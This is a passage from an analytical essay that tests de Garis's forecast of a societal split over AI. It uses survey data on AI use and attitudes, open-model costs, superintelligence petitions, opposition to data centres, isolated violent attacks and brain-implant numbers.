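The differences **between countries** are larger. Eurostat reports that in 2025, 56 percent of Norwegians but only 18 percent of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru (2026) put the figure at more than a third across the 38 mostly rich members of the OECD. Ford and Ford cite a study of web traffic in which low-income countries, with somewhat less than a tenth of the world's people, accounted for under 1 percent of visits to ChatGPT.

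Falling prices help with this. Eth and Davidson found that the cost of running a language model was halving every four months. At that rate, work that costs $200 this year would cost $25 next year. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, also make it harder for a few companies to keep prices high or exclude a country. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, open models three months behind can do tasks about 60 percent as long as the leading models can, and that proportion would fall only if the delay grew.

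Neither trend reaches the roughly 2.2 billion people who had no internet connection in 2025. Nor do cheap models give everyone the same amount of AI. The leading companies charge $200 a month for their most generous personal subscriptions, or $2,400 a year, which is more than the average income in sub-Saharan Africa. A typical OpenAI researcher already uses $600 worth of AI a day. If large numbers of AI agents turn out to be much more useful than one chatbot, the important gap will be in how much computing people can afford, which surveys don't measure if they only record whether someone uses AI.

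### Whether opinions form two camps

A split by conviction would require people to take a lasting position for or against the technology. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years.

| Group | Uses chatbots | Expects AI to be bad for society | Expects it to be good for them | Expects it to be bad for them |
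|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 66% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| Republicans | 49% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Democrats | 50% | 43% | 21% | 33% |

The youngest adults use AI most and are also the most pessimistic about it. This counts against any forecast that treats users as supporters and non-users as opponents, because people can think a technology harms society and still use it for their homework.

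Political party makes little difference to Americans' use of AI or their expectations of it, but income makes more. Upper-income Americans are more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally than to harm them, while lower-income Americans are more likely to expect harm. This fits Jedlička's expectation that any conflict will follow people's interests, but 27 percent of lower-income Americans are not sure how AI will affect them, so the group can hardly be called a resistance movement. Pew's tables do not break down the answers by religion.

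One difference between the parties has appeared recently. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats were about equally doubtful that American companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, 65 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. Democrats have also lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, while Republicans have gained some. The change of party in government could explain the shift in views on regulation, but it doesn't as easily explain the gap in confidence in the companies.

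Americans come close to agreeing that AI is advancing too quickly. About two thirds think so, including majorities of every age and ethnic group that Pew reports. About a fifth think the pace is right, and only 2 percent think it is too slow. If de Garis's Cosmists exist among the general public, either they are a very small group or most of them don't think AI is advancing too slowly.

### Polls and petitions on superintelligence

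The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about superhuman machines more directly in a poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured developing it as fast as possible. The institute has an interest in the result, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety. But de Garis's roughly even votes may have depended heavily on offering only yes or no, whereas this poll also offered a conditional answer.

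In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed. The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Few political petitions cut across party and religion in this way, though a list of famous names cannot show what the public thinks.

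Signing the statement does not make someone a Terran, because the statement sets conditions under which people could build artilects. De Garis might reply that the conditions will never be met, so the signatories differ from Terrans only in their wording. That would be true of some signatories, but others do AI research themselves and presumably hope to meet the conditions.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for a slower pace, fits his scheme even less well. More than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed it in July 2026. They build the machines, so they are not Terrans, but Cosmists would not ask for delay. Because they chose to sign, we do not know how many of their colleagues agree. Even so, so many builders asking for delay weakens the premise that Cosmists will hide their work and arm themselves to protect it. De Garis was an early example of a builder with such doubts.

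### Organised opposition and violence

Unfavourable opinions divide a society only when people act on them. Jedlička argues that rival interpretations of AI become politically important when they produce coalitions, demands for particular policies and collective action. Opposition to data centres has produced all three.

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centres in the United States, estimated that this opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous two years. Both figures include delayed projects that may still be built, and the announced value of projects is often inflated. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed letting local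 communities block them.

Local opposition to data centres is the strongest sign so far of organised resistance, but its causes are mostly ordinary. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use, as they might to a factory or an airport, and some of them probably use ChatGPT themselves. They can win concessions on all of these complaints without anyone settling whether superintelligence should exist.

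There has also been some violence. In April 2026 police in San Francisco arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and then threatening the company's headquarters. A few days earlier, someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Nobody was hurt in either attack. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, condemned the attack on Altman.

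De Garis expected the war he predicted to begin with assassinations of company heads, so an attack of this kind deserves attention. But individuals have attacked politicians and executives over many causes that never led to a civil war. The campaigns against AI work mainly through petitions, planning hearings and elections. A better sign of an approaching war would be a large movement that defended such attacks, or companies that answered them with force.

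### Brain implants

Very few people have received the kind of brain implant that might divide humanity biologically. A review published in 2024 counted 67 people who had received implants connecting the brain to a computer in trials up to 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported 21 participants in its trials by January 2026. With later trials in China and elsewhere, the worldwide total is probably in the low hundreds at most.

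All these trials serve medical purposes. The implants record brain signals and translate them into commands, which lets people with paralysis move a cursor, control a robotic arm or produce speech. At best, their users approach what a healthy person can do with a hand and a voice. More than 200,000 people have another kind of implant, which stimulates deep parts of the brain to reduce the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and other disorders. Neither kind raises anyone above the normal human range, so there are no Cyborgs in de Garis's sense.

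The number of people with implants could grow quickly if an implant offered healthy people a real advantage. For now, they can use AI much more easily by typing or talking to it, which requires no surgery.

### The four tests

None of the four kinds of division yet passes all the tests that distinguish a split from a delay.

| Test | Choice | Access | Conviction | Biology or place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
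| Persists across generations | Unlikely so far, since young people use AI most | Unknown for AI, though income gaps between countries have lasted for generations | Too early to know | No, because nobody has inherited an enhancement or settled off Earth |
| Hard to cross over | No, a refuser can start in minutes | Yes for people who are offline, usually no for others | No | Not yet relevant |
| Separate institutions | None based on refusing AI | Only those that countries already have | Campaign groups, but no separate schools, courts or markets | None |
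| Gap widens | Non-users are becoming fewer, but the trend among active refusers is unknown | Yes by income and perhaps by age in the US, no between men and women | Slightly, in the two parties' trust in AI companies | No |

The forecast that refusers will live apart does worst on the first test. Unlike the Amish, people who do without AI do not seem to be passing the habit on to their children. In the EU, 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 use AI, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74, so many non-users must have children or grandchildren who use it.

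Unequal access to the technology is the closest thing so far to a division, especially between countries. People in poor countries cannot individually choose to have reliable electricity, fast connections and a large computing budget, and they already live under separate governments. The technology did not create this division, but it could deepen it if returns to large amounts of computing grow faster than prices fall, or reduce it if village clinics and schools can use cheap models for help they could never have paid for otherwise.
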